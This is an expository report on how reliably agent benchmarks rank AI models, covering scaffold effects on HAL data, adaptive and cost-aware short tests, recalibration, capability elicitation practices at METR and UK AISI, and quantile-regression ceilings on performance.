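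Scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents run at Princeton University, illustrate the reason. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified for a specialised coding scaffold, SWE-agent, and a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet leads by 22 points in either scaffold. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than either of the others, and unequal losses like this can change the models' order.

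### Why more tasks stop helping

Suppose the models' abilities have a variance of 1 and the model–scaffold interaction has a variance of 0.5. As the number of tasks grows, the last two terms in the model formula shrink towards zero, but the interaction term stays the same. With one scaffold, reliability therefore can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Averaging over four scaffolds reduces the interaction variance to 0.125 and raises the maximum reliability to 0.89.

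The next table also limits each model to 100 runs. It assumes a variance of 1 for models' strengths on particular tasks and 3.29 for the remaining variation, the standard value for pass-or-fail results in log-odds. If abilities and errors follow bell curves, reliability also determines how often two randomly chosen models will be ranked in the right order.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
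| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.77 | 84% |
| 25 | 4 | 0.83 | 87% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.89 | 89% |

Twenty-five tasks in four scaffolds rank models more reliably than unlimited tasks in one scaffold. Reliability is similarly limited when language models grade the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that some judges may favour some systems, and that adding questions does not reduce this kind of error.

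### Reliability on nine agent benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAL with 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses a later version with 29,923 runs, 1,117 tasks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. This version has large gaps in coverage, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 scaffolds each appear on only one benchmark. Much of the overlap that connects the data comes from nine models that ran on every benchmark and a general-purpose scaffold used on eight.

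The researchers estimated the variances separately for each benchmark and put them into the two formulas:

| Benchmark | Models | Pairings tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, unlimited tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
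| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| Tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
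| Online Mind2Web (using live websites) | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, the gain on tau-bench Airline. At a reliability of 0.148, a ranking would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

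The high figures for systems describe the whole range of systems, including some very weak ones, so they don't mean that a leaderboard can separate neighbouring entries. *Coding Agents Have Converged* tested 29 pairs of neighbouring entries on the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified and couldn't separate any of them.

The researchers also estimated *inter-scaffold reliability*, the agreement between two randomly chosen scaffolds used to test the same models on the same tasks. It was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852. Agreement on Online Mind2Web may be low because, in Kapoor and colleagues' results, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a browser automation tool, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

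Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves, even when its total score hardly changes. Analyzing all nine benchmarks together, the researchers estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models.

Judging by the published variance estimates, the table's figures for models appear to be for rankings made with a single scaffold. If so, adding scaffolds would improve reliability far more than adding tasks. For Online Mind2Web, the reliability ceiling would rise from 0.153 to about 0.27 with two scaffolds and 0.42 with four.

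### How much the data can support

The estimates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain. The 95% interval for scaffold agreement on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two scaffolds might produce almost unrelated rankings or moderately similar ones. On CORE-Bench Hard, the interval is 0.631 to 0.947.

Some of the figures may depend more on the prior than on the results. USACO has 13 models and 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, at most two did. When a model has run in only one scaffold, its ability can't be separated from its interaction with that scaffold. The data then determine only the sum of the two variances, and since both have the same prior, the estimated ceiling will be near 0.5 whatever its true value. The 0.552 for SWE-bench Verified Mini may mostly reflect the prior. But Kapoor and colleagues had compared both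 scaffolds on that benchmark for 12 models, so the later dataset may be missing some runs or list the same model under two names.

The tau-bench and SciCode results also have problems. Kapoor and colleagues excluded tau-bench's few-shot scaffold because it overlapped with the test tasks, but the later dataset lists it among the three tau-bench scaffolds. Every model solved fewer than 10% of the SciCode tasks. At such low scores, a difference of one or two tasks is large in log-odds, so the ranking looks more reliable than it would in percentage points.

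*Coding Agents Have Converged* provides better evidence that interactions between models and scaffolds are real. It examined nine cases on SWE-bench in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. In six, the difference between the scaffolds depended significantly on the model, even after a correction for testing nine cases. The ranking of two scaffolds, Agentless and one from the company EPAM, reversed depending on whether the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

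The choice of scaffolds matters as well as their number. Generalizability theory treats the tested scaffolds as a random sample from those the evaluator cares about. HAL mostly pairs a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, which usually does worse. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the general-purpose scaffold did worse in 11 of Kapoor and colleagues' 12 comparisons. Model rankings might be much more similar across two well-made specialised scaffolds. An evaluator who would never use a weak scaffold should leave it out of the sample, just as Brennan's investigator decides which raters are acceptable.

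### Spreading the budget over benchmarks

If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, the choice of benchmark is another source of error, because a model may be unusually good at, say, customer service. The pooled analysis of all nine benchmarks estimates how large each source is. With $n_b$ benchmarks, $n_s$ scaffolds and $N$ tasks in total, its average estimates give roughly

$$R = \frac{0.61}{0.61 + \dfrac{0.27}{n_b} + \dfrac{0.13}{n_s} + \dfrac{0.30}{n_b n_s} + \dfrac{0.77}{N} + \dfrac{3.29}{N n_s}}$$

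The 0.61 is the variance of the models' general ability. The 0.27 comes from models that are better on some benchmarks than on others, the 0.13 from model–scaffold interactions that persist across benchmarks, and the 0.30 from interactions specific to one benchmark. Here are three ways to spend 126 runs per model:

| Design | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| 126 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 0.45 |
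| 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, one scaffold | 0.73 |
| 7 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, two scaffolds | 0.80 |

The first two rows are close to the published projections, which rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Spreading the tasks over benchmarks reduces the 0.27 and 0.30 terms but not the 0.13 term. In the second row, the 0.13 term is more than half of the error, so a second scaffold reduces the error more than the tasks it replaces would.

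However, the variance estimate of 0.13 is imprecise. Only two scaffolds appear on more than one benchmark, so the data contain little information about interactions that persist across benchmarks. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.37, and that uncertainty alone could move the 0.73 anywhere between 0.57 and 0.86.

Running everything in the HAL data costs more than $47,000. The researchers project that running an equal number of tasks per benchmark would achieve comparable reliability for about $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would achieve a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less than the full run. These projections leave out the work of setting up each benchmark, which Kapoor and colleagues say could take a person-week before HAL existed. An equal split also may not be the cheapest design, because evaluating a model cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench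 and over $450 on Online Mind2Web.

Benchmarks also differ in how much they add to reliability. When the researchers removed one benchmark at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, because it separates strong models from weak ones especially well. A new benchmark on which all models score about the same would add much less than the formula suggests. Using more benchmarks also generally helps in a second dataset, Harbor Index, but it has only 82 tasks, spread over 29 benchmarks.

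### A check against outside benchmarks

A reliable ranking can still measure something other than what the evaluator wanted. The researchers therefore compared their estimates of general ability with results on four benchmarks outside their data. Where an outside benchmark overlapped with one in HAL, they removed the HAL version first. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

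| Outside benchmark | Models in common | Plain average of HAL scores | Estimated ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Tau²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

On average, the estimated abilities had a tau of 0.79, so they put about 89% of pairs in the same order as the outside benchmarks. The plain averages had a tau of 0.46, or about 73% of pairs. The estimated abilities did better on all four benchmarks, but with so few models, every 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. They also did better in an analysis that combined the four, by 0.63 to 0.43.

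Much of the improvement may come from filling gaps in the data. A plain average overrates a model that ran mostly on easy benchmarks or in good scaffolds, and the statistical model corrects for this. The check is therefore good evidence for using the method to adjust incomplete leaderboards, but weaker evidence of how well it handles interactions with scaffolds.

### The same test with different models

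Reliability also depends on how much the ranked models differ in ability. In the earlier example, the models' abilities had a variance of 1 and the interaction variance was 0.5, which gave a ceiling of 0.67 with one scaffold. With the same interaction variance, the ceiling would be 0.89 if the abilities had a variance of 4, and 0.33 if they had a variance of 0.25. A benchmark that reliably ranks models from several years may therefore be unable to rank this year's best models, because their abilities are closer together.

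*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a study of ranking agents from small subsets of tasks, found that changing the scaffold changes scores but leaves rankings roughly the same. It suggests two possible explanations: a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and scaffolds tuned to particular models may be too rare to affect the overall order. The first applies only to models that are far apart in capability, so it gives little reassurance to someone comparing two flagship models.

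For close comparisons, the smallest difference that a test can detect is more useful than reliability. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calculates this difference as $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance that can change the ranking. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the example has an error variance of 0.5, so two models must differ by 1.96 in log-odds, which is about the difference between success rates of 50% and 88%. With four scaffolds, the threshold falls to 0.98, or about the difference between 50% and 73%. These thresholds don't depend on which other models are in the ranking.

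Reliability is also hard to estimate from a small number of models. Gringras applied generalizability theory to the safety experiment with six models and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.25 for a combined safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, but that figure measures their average effect, which wouldn't change a ranking.

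Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) has paused adding new models, so its data cover older models than the ones evaluators now want to rank. New scaffolds can also overturn earlier conclusions. HAL's site reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench with a scaffold using Claude Code than with the benchmark's own scaffold. After also correcting some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved.

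### Rankings and thresholds

Some decisions depend on a model's absolute score rather than its rank, for example when a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of dangerous tasks. The error must then include everything that shifts all models' scores together, such as hard tasks and weak scaffolds. In the HAL data, absolute scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several their reliability stays near zero however many tasks are added. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* concludes that the data can't support reliable absolute scores for models.

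Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 rank in the same order in both of HAL's coding scaffolds. But Sonnet would pass a 50% threshold in SWE-agent, where it scored 68%, and fail it in the general-purpose scaffold, where it scored 34%.

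## How few tests can place a new model on the scale?

A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs hundreds of dollars, but an evaluator may not need all 500 tasks. If earlier systems' results show how hard each task is, a few dozen well-chosen tasks can be enough to estimate roughly where a new system falls on the same scale.

### Choosing the next task

Adaptive testing chooses each task according to how the system did on the previous ones. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

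1. Start with a prior for the system's ability.
2. Find the unused task whose outcome is most uncertain at the current estimate. In the Rasch model, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability.
3. Run that task and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the uncertainty falls below a chosen limit.

If the chance of success on a task is $p$, a pass or fail provides this much information about ability:

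$$I = p(1-p)$$

A task with an expected success rate of 50% provides 0.25 units of information about a model's ability, and one with a rate of 90% provides 0.09, so it takes almost three of the easier tasks to match one of the harder ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Forty tasks at 50% give a standard error of 0.32 in log-odds, while forty at 90% give 0.53.

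Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A pass on a task of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to 0.40, so the next task should have a difficulty near 0.40. If the system fails that one, the estimate drops to 0.07. If the evaluator had instead started with a task that a system at 0 passes 90% of the time, a pass would have raised the estimate by only 0.09. A failure would have lowered it by 0.80, but failures on such a task are rare.

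Comparing two systems of similar ability takes many tasks, even when the tasks are chosen perfectly. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 in log-odds, such as between success rates of 50% and 60%, each system needs about 390 tasks at maximum information. In the two-parameter model, a task's information is multiplied by the square of its slope, so tasks with a slope of 2 would reduce the number to about 100.

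### Starting from the model and the scaffold

Ge and colleagues tested adaptive selection on SWE-bench Verified with 30 held-out pairings of model and scaffold. For each pairing, they used the additive model's prediction from other pairings as the prior.

Before the first task, the prior's ability estimates had an average error of 0.79 in log-odds, measured against estimates from the full benchmark. For a system that solves half the tasks, an error of that size means predicting that it solves 31% or 69%. Random testing with a vague prior needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about forty tasks, the methods had converged, because the results outweighed the prior.

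Ten tasks cost only about $7 to $10, so the prior saves little money. Most of the saving comes from stopping after a few dozen tasks.

A newly released model has no such prior. The evaluator can still use the known task difficulties but must start with a vaguer guess, perhaps the ability of the model's predecessor with a wide range around it. The test also measures the model and scaffold together, and an evaluator who uses only one scaffold can't separate their effects, whatever tasks they choose.

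Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, measured how far estimates from a few tasks fall from a system's full score. For each system, they calibrated the tasks without any results from the same family of models. These are the average errors in percentage points, using two-parameter IRT:

| Tasks run | SWE-bench Verified, random | SWE-bench Verified, adaptive | Terminal-Bench 2.0, random | Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive |
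| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Guessing that a new system will get the average score of the other systems, without running any tests, gives errors of 13.9 and 15.5 points. Running twenty adaptive tasks reduces both errors to less than 4 points, which is accurate enough to tell a strong system from a mediocre one but not to separate systems ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

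Johnson and Helm also used the record of each attempt. A language model summarised how the agent had understood the problem, found the relevant code and checked its fix, and they compared these summaries with those of earlier systems. With one random task on SWE-bench Verified, adding this information reduced the error from 12.7 points to 8.1. With 20 random tasks, it reduced the error only from 4.8 points to 4.3.

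Adaptive selection can still help when the evaluator wants more precision. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, adaptive selection reached the target error after 140 tasks, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order.

### Informative tasks can give a misleading score

The tasks most useful for measuring ability aren't necessarily typical of the benchmark. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) predicted full scores on four software benchmarks from a tenth of the tasks in each. The average error was 17.6 points when they chose the most informative tasks regardless of difficulty, and 4.1 points when they chose the most informative tasks from each level of difficulty. Ignoring difficulty tended to select very hard tasks that resembled one another. It affected the ranking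 much less, with about 91% of pairs in the right order instead of 94%.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, found a related problem with an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users at Meta. They calibrated 519 questions on 287 runs of the agent and predicted the scores of 287 later runs. The table gives the average errors in percentage points:

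| Questions run | Random | Adaptive, one ability | Fixed set spread over difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With 50 questions, adaptive testing did worse than choosing questions at random. This was probably partly because the procedure assumed a single ability and so did nothing to ensure that it covered different kinds of question. A multidimensional version had lower errors than random selection at every test length. Its errors were 2.0 points at 100 questions and 1.0 at 200.

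The team nevertheless deployed the fixed sets. A fixed set can run in parallel, while an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next question. A fixed set also makes it easy to see which questions the agent starts failing after a change.

### Choosing by cost

Two tests with the same number of questions can differ greatly in cost. With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables from one reasoning benchmark costs 60 times as much as one about world religions from MMLU. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the value of each question by the average number of tokens that earlier models used on it. If one question is worth 0.25 and uses 5,000 tokens, and another is worth 0.15 and uses 500, the second is worth six times as much per token.

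One study used results from 65 models on 109,564 questions. In each trial, 55 models were used for calibration and the other ten were treated as new. Each new model answered selected questions from 16 tasks, where a task is a benchmark or a section of one, and the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The statistical model described each AI model by a general ability and further dimensions. The method selected each question to minimize the expected uncertainty about the predicted scores.

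After 16 questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points. Considering token use when choosing questions cut the tokens needed to reach that error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions by fewest tokens alone worked much worse, because many of them provided little information about ability.

Increasing the number of questions from 16 to 128 only brought the error below 6 points. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the scores being predicted, since each is an average over 128 questions. For a model that solves about half of them, this variation alone would put even a perfect prediction off by about 3.5 points.

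The 112 tasks were new to the model under test, but the method had the other 55 models' answers to them, so the result doesn't show that 16 questions can predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. The questions were mostly short, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, though a small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no significant loss of accuracy when it reasoned. The token savings may not carry over to agents, since a single agent task often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

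### When the scaffold is new

A short test relies on difficulties estimated from earlier systems, which may be wrong for a system in an unfamiliar scaffold. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga examined this on eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. He selected tasks using some of the systems, then used the remaining systems' results on those tasks to predict their full scores and their order:

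| Systems left out when selecting tasks | Rank correlation | Share of variation in scores predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system at a time | 0.95 | 90% |
| Each new system, in order of submission | 0.90 | 71% |
| All systems in one scaffold | 0.92 | 65% |
| A random fifth of the systems | 0.90 | 54% |

The figures use whichever selection method did best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. The ranking of systems remains much more reliable than the predicted scores.

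Ndzomga's explanation is that predicting the order of systems requires less of the data than predicting their scores. Suppose that in the old scaffolds, a system's full score is 0.8 times its short-test score plus 10 points. Three systems in a new scaffold score 30%, 50% and 70% on the short test, so the evaluator predicts full scores of 34%, 50% and 66%. If the multiplier in the new scaffold is 0.6, their full scores are 28%, 40% and 52%. The predictions are up to 14 points too high, but the order is right.

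The new scaffold can't be the only reason score predictions get worse, because they are worst in the last row, where most of the scaffolds are already familiar. On the smaller benchmarks, a random fifth contains only three to eight systems, and the share of variation predicted is unstable in groups that small.

The study shows that a short test can reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of systems, but the rank correlation doesn't show that models keep their order when they change scaffolds. Each system's short and full scores come from the same runs in the same scaffold, and the short test's tasks are part of the full benchmark. If the full ranking is a poor guide to the models' capabilities, as the reliability estimates suggest for several of the same benchmarks, the short test will be a poor guide too.

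For routine rankings, Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six benchmarks where he could test the rule by holding out whole scaffolds, the rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.98. The saving per system ranged from about $10 on tau-bench Airline to $189 on Online Mind2Web. The rule fails on SciCode, where only about four of the 65 tasks are in that range.

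### When to recalibrate

A scaffold that makes every task easier by the same amount in log-odds causes no problem for a short test, because it only raises the system's ability estimate. But a short test can mislead when a new scaffold or tool helps with some tasks and not others. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks require looking up facts and half require calculation, and earlier systems solved 50% of each. A new search tool raises success on the look-up tasks to 90% and leaves the others unchanged, so the full score should be 70%. A test of ten tasks chosen only for their difficulty might include eight look-up tasks, and its expected score would then be 82%.

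Some changes of scaffold have more even effects. She and Lin applied their fixed sets of questions, without recalibration, to five other families of agents with different scaffolds, tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.5 points, almost the same as for the original agent. But 200 questions are 39% of that benchmark, so they observed much of the score directly. They still recommend recalibrating after any material change to the models, prompts, tools or execution software, and running the full benchmark from time to time.

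A more capable model can also make the old calibration unreliable. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) calibrated short tests on weaker models and then tried them on the strongest 30% of models. A random sample of questions beat every structured method except one. This is a serious limitation when evaluating a new flagship model, which is often stronger than every model in the calibration data.

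Adding a random sample of tasks to the selected ones is a sensible precaution. The average score on the random tasks estimates the full score without relying on the old difficulty estimates, and comparing predicted with actual results on each kind of task can show whether some kinds are affected more than others. With 30 random tasks, the standard error is about 9 percentage points at a score of 50%, so the sample will detect only large shifts.

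A short test is therefore reasonable for ranking systems that differ clearly in capability, when their models and assistance resemble those in the calibration data. If the decision depends on an absolute score, or if the assistance adds a new kind of help, such as internet access or feedback on wrong answers, the evaluator should run the full benchmark. Ndzomga suggests that five to ten full runs are enough for a first estimate of task difficulty, and about fifteen for a stable selection of tasks. After a change in assistance, those runs should include several models, because runs of a single model can't show whether a task has become easier for all models or only for that one.

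## How far can an estimate be from what the model can do?

Evaluators usually read a score as a lower bound on the best performance a model could reach. A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but if it fails, the obstacle could be the model, the prompt, the tools or the budget. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, call a capability hidden when some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know which prompt. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

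A prompt isn't "reasonable" if it supplies the capability being tested. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to act as a professional translator, but if the prompt included a French–English dictionary, the score would partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model's knowledge of French.

The bound also has to allow for luck. If a system solves 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the evaluator can be about 95% confident only that the true success rate is above 42%.

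### What elicitation work consists of

Elicitation takes engineers' time, computing power and sometimes further training. Engineers read the records of failed attempts, rewrite prompts and repair tools. With more computing power, they can run the model for longer, or generate several candidate answers and pick one. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task. This changes the model itself, so a score after fine-tuning shows what someone with fine-tuning access could achieve.

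In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) sorts the causes of failure into three kinds:

- A *spurious* bottleneck is easy to fix and isn't a real limit on the model. GPT-OSS-120B's trouble with text-based tool calls is probably an example, since its scores rose sharply with the built-in format.
- A *real* bottleneck has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill.
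- A *tradeoff* has an obvious fix that might do harm on other tasks. Telling a model to keep revising its answer may help with software and hurt with medical questions, where models often replaced good answers with worse ones.

METR wants evaluators to fix every spurious bottleneck, including those that first appear in the final test. It wants them to try in good faith to overcome real bottlenecks on a separate development set of tasks, and then to count any remaining failures.

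METR's *Autonomy evals guide* describes this as a compromise between safety and cost. The intended effort is what a small team experienced in such evaluations could manage within a month. METR acknowledges that the result can still be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or too high if evaluators dismiss real failures as spurious.

METR had only about ten days to work on OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

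UK AISI has a checklist for the same kind of work. Researchers choose a baseline to measure improvements against, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They must also avoid data leakage, so they shouldn't score the final scaffold on the tasks they used to improve it. They also report the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

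Both procedures still require judgment. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and METR's categories depend on someone deciding what counts as an easy fix. Two competent teams could therefore follow the same guidelines and get different scores.

### How much has elicitation added?

The benefit of elicitation can be expressed as a *compute-equivalent gain*. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a summary from March 2024, defines this as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40%, and a model trained with five times as much compute scores 50%. If a better prompt also brings the first model to 50%, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The five- to twenty-fold figures that UK AISI cites from 2023 research are compute-equivalent gains.

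Those figures don't carry over easily to a new model. Two techniques that each give a gain of 5 won't give a gain of 25 together if they fix the same weakness. The calculation also requires comparison models whose training compute is known, and most leading developers no longer publish that number.

METR (2024) tested the effect of its own elicitation work on 195 tasks that it hadn't used during development. In a very simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The post-trained version from June 2023 solved about 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

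METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's capability dramatically once its developer has trained it competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, so they may have overstated the effect of OpenAI's work. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which may have limited the gains from their own work. They also ran two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold, so it is apparently easy to lower an agent's performance by accident.

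A year later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple scaffold, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, which more than triples the odds of success. Chance explains very little of this gap, because the benchmark has 500 tasks. But the best scaffolds often included prompts written for this benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating the bug and for writing tests, so part of the gain might not appear on other software work.

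Pimpale and colleagues used both kinds of result to forecast scores. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of successive leading models in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers, and then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation.

The weak forecast was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by then, solved about 77% even in the simple mini-SWE-agent, within a point of its score in OpenHands. The strong forecast was probably somewhat too high. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, averaged over 25 trials.

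On this benchmark, the difference between a simple and an elaborate scaffold shrank from 29 points to about one. Developers now train models to work as agents and to reason before acting, which probably provides much of the benefit that the best scaffolds gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large gaps remain elsewhere, for instance between Starace's scaffolds on GAIA and between token budgets in UK AISI's cyber exercises.

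A measured gap can also be small because few people have tried to get higher scores with better elicitation. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong elicitation. They thought the forecasts were close because people had put far less effort into Cybench than into SWE-bench.

### Older models and weak elicitation in published research

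Readers of academic papers face a further problem, because the model in a paper is often not the best one available. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming and other fields, and found 18,574 published since 2022. They separated the age and tier of the model from the way the researchers had used it:

| Possible source of lag | Measure | Result |
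| --- | --- | --- |
| Older or weaker model | Distance in ECI from the best model available at the time of the test | Median 10.45 points |
| Cheaper model of the same generation | Distance in ECI from a stronger sibling released within 90 days | Median 12.63 points, where there was such a sibling |
| Elicitation | Papers on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 21.2% of full texts |
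| Elicitation | Papers on models able to use tools that state whether they had any | 5.6% of full texts |

A lag of 10.45 points is roughly the difference between scoring 50% and 70% on WeirdML, the programming benchmark used earlier to illustrate the ECI. The lag grew by about 4 points per year.

The median lag depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers don't say, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay gives a median of 14.84 points, and assuming a year gives 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and have a model with an ECI score, the median is 3.52. Those papers may be unusually careful, so the true median could be higher.

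The sibling figure is even less robust. It covers 4,014 papers, and 2,588 of them compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 would make the gap 91 days, which would exclude those comparisons and lower the median to 8.54 points. The figure also can't be used to show that a lag exists, because it includes only papers that had a stronger sibling available.

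Neither ECI figure measures weak elicitation, because a paper that tested the best available model with a terrible prompt would have a lag of zero. The reporting rates don't measure it either, because researchers may have used good settings without describing them. Gringras and Salahshoor sketch how nine downgrades could lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use scores measured on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older or weaker model. They offer the sketch as an illustration, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the elicitation gap.

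They didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. The risk of misreading is still considerable, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Readers can use the ECI to correct roughly for a model's age, but they have no comparable way to correct for elicitation.

### Estimating a ceiling from many models

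Nobody can observe the best performance a model could reach, but results from many similar models give some information about it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores of several thousand models, which different groups had post-trained in different ways, against the compute used to train each model's base model. It then fits a curve that about 98% of the scores should fall below.

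They use the 98th percentile because the highest score of all may be an outlier. The method is called quantile regression. It chooses the curve $q$ that minimises a lopsided penalty on each score $y$:

$$\ell(y,q) = \begin{cases} 0.98\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ 0.02\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

A score above the curve costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve upwards. Suppose 100 models used the same compute, with 2 above the curve and 98 below. Raising the curve by one point saves 0.98 for each of the 2 and costs 0.02 for each of the 98. Both come to 1.96, so the curve stays where it is. (The published version smooths the corner where the two penalties meet.)

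For base models trained with $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the estimated ceiling was 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA. To check whether such ceilings last, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The ceiling for mathematics kept rising, but on four of six benchmarks the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is reasonably stable, though a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models beat the ceiling as intended.

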